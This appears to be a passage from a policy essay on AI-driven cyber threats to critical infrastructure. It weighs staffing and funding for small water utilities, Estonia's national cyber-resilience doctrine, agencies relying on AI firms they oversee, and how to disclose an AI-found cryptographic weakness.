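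Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that officials have feared for years that AI would soon find and combine flaws in the systems behind public utilities. But AI also makes older attack methods easier for beginners. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November assessment by Congress's audit office, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to run a widespread attack in February. The attacker used stolen logins to get into devices that had weak passwords and no multifactor authentication.

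Suppose a small town's utility has one technician, who can spare four hours a week for security, or 208 hours a year. The hours below are invented but plausible.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Take the pump controllers off the public internet | 8 |
| Add a second check to remote logins | 16 |
| Back up the controllers' programs and practice restoring them | 24 |
| Practice running the plant by hand | 16 |
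| Check and fix 50 software flaws, at three hours each | 150 |
| Total | 214 |

The technician would need slightly more than a year. If a new AI model found 200 flaws instead of 50, the total would rise to 664 hours, or more than three years at the same pace. If someone then showed that only 10 of the 200 flaws were dangerous in this plant, the total would fall to 94 hours, or about six months. A model can help rank the flaws, but the ranking also requires someone who knows which pump the town can't do without.

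The utility therefore needs a person more than a subscription. An engineer who worked 1,800 hours a year and served 20 utilities could give each one 90 hours, almost enough for the short list. At $200,000 a year, the engineer would cost each utility $10,000. Covering all 50,000 community water systems this way would take 2,500 engineers and about $500 million a year. That is roughly what the administration proposed to cut from CISA, and half of what OpenAI has committed in subsidized access and support. Finding 2,500 suitable engineers would be difficult, so a program would have to start with the utilities that serve the most people or have the worst security.

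Funding would also have to come with some regulatory authority. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees drinking water, told states to check cybersecurity during regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two water industry groups challenged this in court, and the EPA withdrew the instruction that October. A federal law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and write emergency plans, but it doesn't require them to fix any particular weakness. If OpenAI's proposed duty on "users" to secure their systems is to include water utilities, Congress would have to decide who inspects the utilities' security and who pays when a poor town fails an inspection.

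### Leiserson's request to Congress

In early December, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit research group, testified before two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee. He had worked on cyber policy in the Biden White House. His testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), uses three recent cyber incidents and one technology outage to illustrate the problems defenders face.

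Leiserson asked Congress for leadership "to shore up our institutions" and to rally the public for what he called "the coming storm". He was right to ask Congress, which controls CISA's budget and could give CAISI a permanent basis in law. He also usefully discussed an ordinary outage alongside the attacks, since a hospital that loses its records system needs paper forms and working backups whether the cause was an attack or a faulty update.

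CSIS's proposals are more concrete than a call for leadership, and easier to check afterwards. It wants Congress to require, or at least strongly encourage, a thorough diagnosis of government and civilian networks, and to appropriate money for small businesses, open-source software and critical infrastructure, including local utilities. Congress should fund the diagnosis and the repairs together, because a diagnosis alone would mostly give technicians a longer list of problems to fix.

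### Estonia starts with what must not fail

Estonians have thought about this problem since 2007, when cyberattacks disrupted their government, banks and news sites. In June 2026, ten Estonian experts from government, business and academia published *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), a doctrine for defending a whole country against attacks made cheaper by AI. It argues that most countries now face more attacks than they have the capacity to stop. A defender's effort grows steadily with the number of attacks, while AI makes each attack cheaper, so a country can't win by matching attackers' spending. The doctrine's goals are to make defense cheaper, make attacks more expensive, and keep any single incident from being decisive.

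The doctrine has six policies:

- Designate a "Minimum Viable State", the services that must keep working whatever happens.
- Harden the systems that the rest of the country relies on for trust.
- Raise the general level of security with standards that the state can enforce.
- Defend at machine speed, within the law.
- Mobilize the whole country for cyber defense.
- Protect democratic trust by telling the public about incidents early.

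Several of these overlap with OpenAI's proposals, which also call for enforceable duties and faster defense. The largest difference is that OpenAI starts by asking who should have a powerful tool, while the Estonians start by choosing what the country can't do without. The starting point affects how a water utility spends its time. A utility that starts with an AI scan may get 200 findings from its website, billing system, office computers and pumps. If it first considers the service it provides, it will notice that the town can live without bills for a month but not without clean water for a day, and it can spend its first 50 hours on the pumps and chlorine controls.

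Prioritizing some services also means telling others that they come later, which elected officials dislike doing. The United States already has 16 critical infrastructure sectors, too many for CISA to use the list to decide where to send an adviser first.

The doctrine would be harder to apply in the United States, where water systems, hospitals and schools belong to thousands of towns, companies and charities. Estonia has about 1.4 million people, a strong central government and digital public services that the state designed to work together. It also keeps copies of important state records on servers in Luxembourg so that the government could keep working after an attack at home. A US state governor could still apply the doctrine on a small scale by listing, for example, the 50 water plants and hospitals whose failure would hurt the most people, and sending help to those first.

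Raieste and one of his co-authors work for Nortal, a technology company that sells services to governments, and two others work for banks. So the Estonians also wrote public policy with people who may profit from it. But four of the ten authors are government officials, and none works for a company that builds frontier models.

### Agencies that rely on the companies they oversee

OpenAI wants public bodies to have more technical skill, and it is offering to supply some of it. In August it announced *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, an initiative to give oversight bodies the tools, training and expertise to supervise how governments use AI for national security. Because OpenAI also sells AI to defense organizations, an inspector might learn how to judge a military AI system from the company that built its underlying model.

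Public bodies have good reasons to accept some of this help. An inspector who has never used an AI agent will miss things, and the people who know most about a frontier model work for its developer. CAISI can't test an unreleased model unless the company gives it access. Public bodies that refuse all help could stay independent but know too little about AI.

Aviation shows the risk of an agency depending on a company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's planes because they had the expertise and the agency was short of staff. The agency still cared about safety, but it had come to rely on Boeing for the information it needed to disagree with the company. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress tightened those arrangements in 2020.

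How much this matters depends on the organization's role. MS-ISAC gives advice and doesn't regulate OpenAI, so the danger is a biased recommendation. OpenAI lists the Center for Internet Security as a signatory of the August letter calling for more AI in cyber defense. If the pilot goes badly, the center will have to report disappointing results about a partner and a cause it has publicly supported. Publishing the results in full and trying another company's models would make its advice easier to trust.

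CAISI needs stricter rules because it would judge the companies directly. It could accept model access and technical explanations from them, but write its own tests, keep those tests secret from developers, and pay for its own staff and computing. The need for this independence is the strongest argument for public money. A center with $10 million is more likely than one with $100 million to borrow a company's tools, tests and engineers, even if everyone involved is honest.

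### Who should know about a weakness in cryptography

Some findings are more dangerous to share than ordinary software flaws. If an AI company's model found a weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent a message, the company might report it to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's main codebreaking agency. The NSA might then ask the company to keep the details secret and stop its research.

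A weakness in a cryptographic method can be much harder to repair than the missing check on the hospital's test-results page. One company can patch that page, but thousands of products may use the same method, including old pump controllers that nobody can update. In 2024 the US standards agency published replacements for methods that a future quantum computer could break, and it plans to finish retiring the old ones by 2035. If an AI model found a practical attack on a common method tomorrow, engineers would not have 11 years to replace it, which is a serious argument for keeping the details secret while they work.

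But the NSA is an awkward choice of gatekeeper. It protects US government systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so it may want to use a flaw that everyone else would want fixed. The agency once kept a Windows flaw secret for years so it could use it for spying. Someone stole the exploit, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Two months later, criminals used the exploit to spread the WannaCry malware, which forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The hospitals had unknowingly been exposed to the flaw for years, and many had not installed the patch in time.

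Stopping the company's research might not keep the weakness secret for long. Open-weight models have been only months behind closed ones on other hacking skills, so someone else could find it fairly soon. A pause at one company would delay people who were willing to report what they found, while researchers elsewhere continued.

Someone would still have to decide who hears about the finding before the public does. The people who maintain cryptographic standards and widely used software need to know early because they have to build the replacement. A body whose only job is defense should help decide when to tell everyone else, so that the NSA and the company don't decide alone. CISA would be the natural candidate if it had the staff. Hospitals and utilities can begin preparing without the details by listing which of their systems use encryption and which of those their suppliers can still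 update. The technician could start that list this month, and an AI agent could do much of the work.
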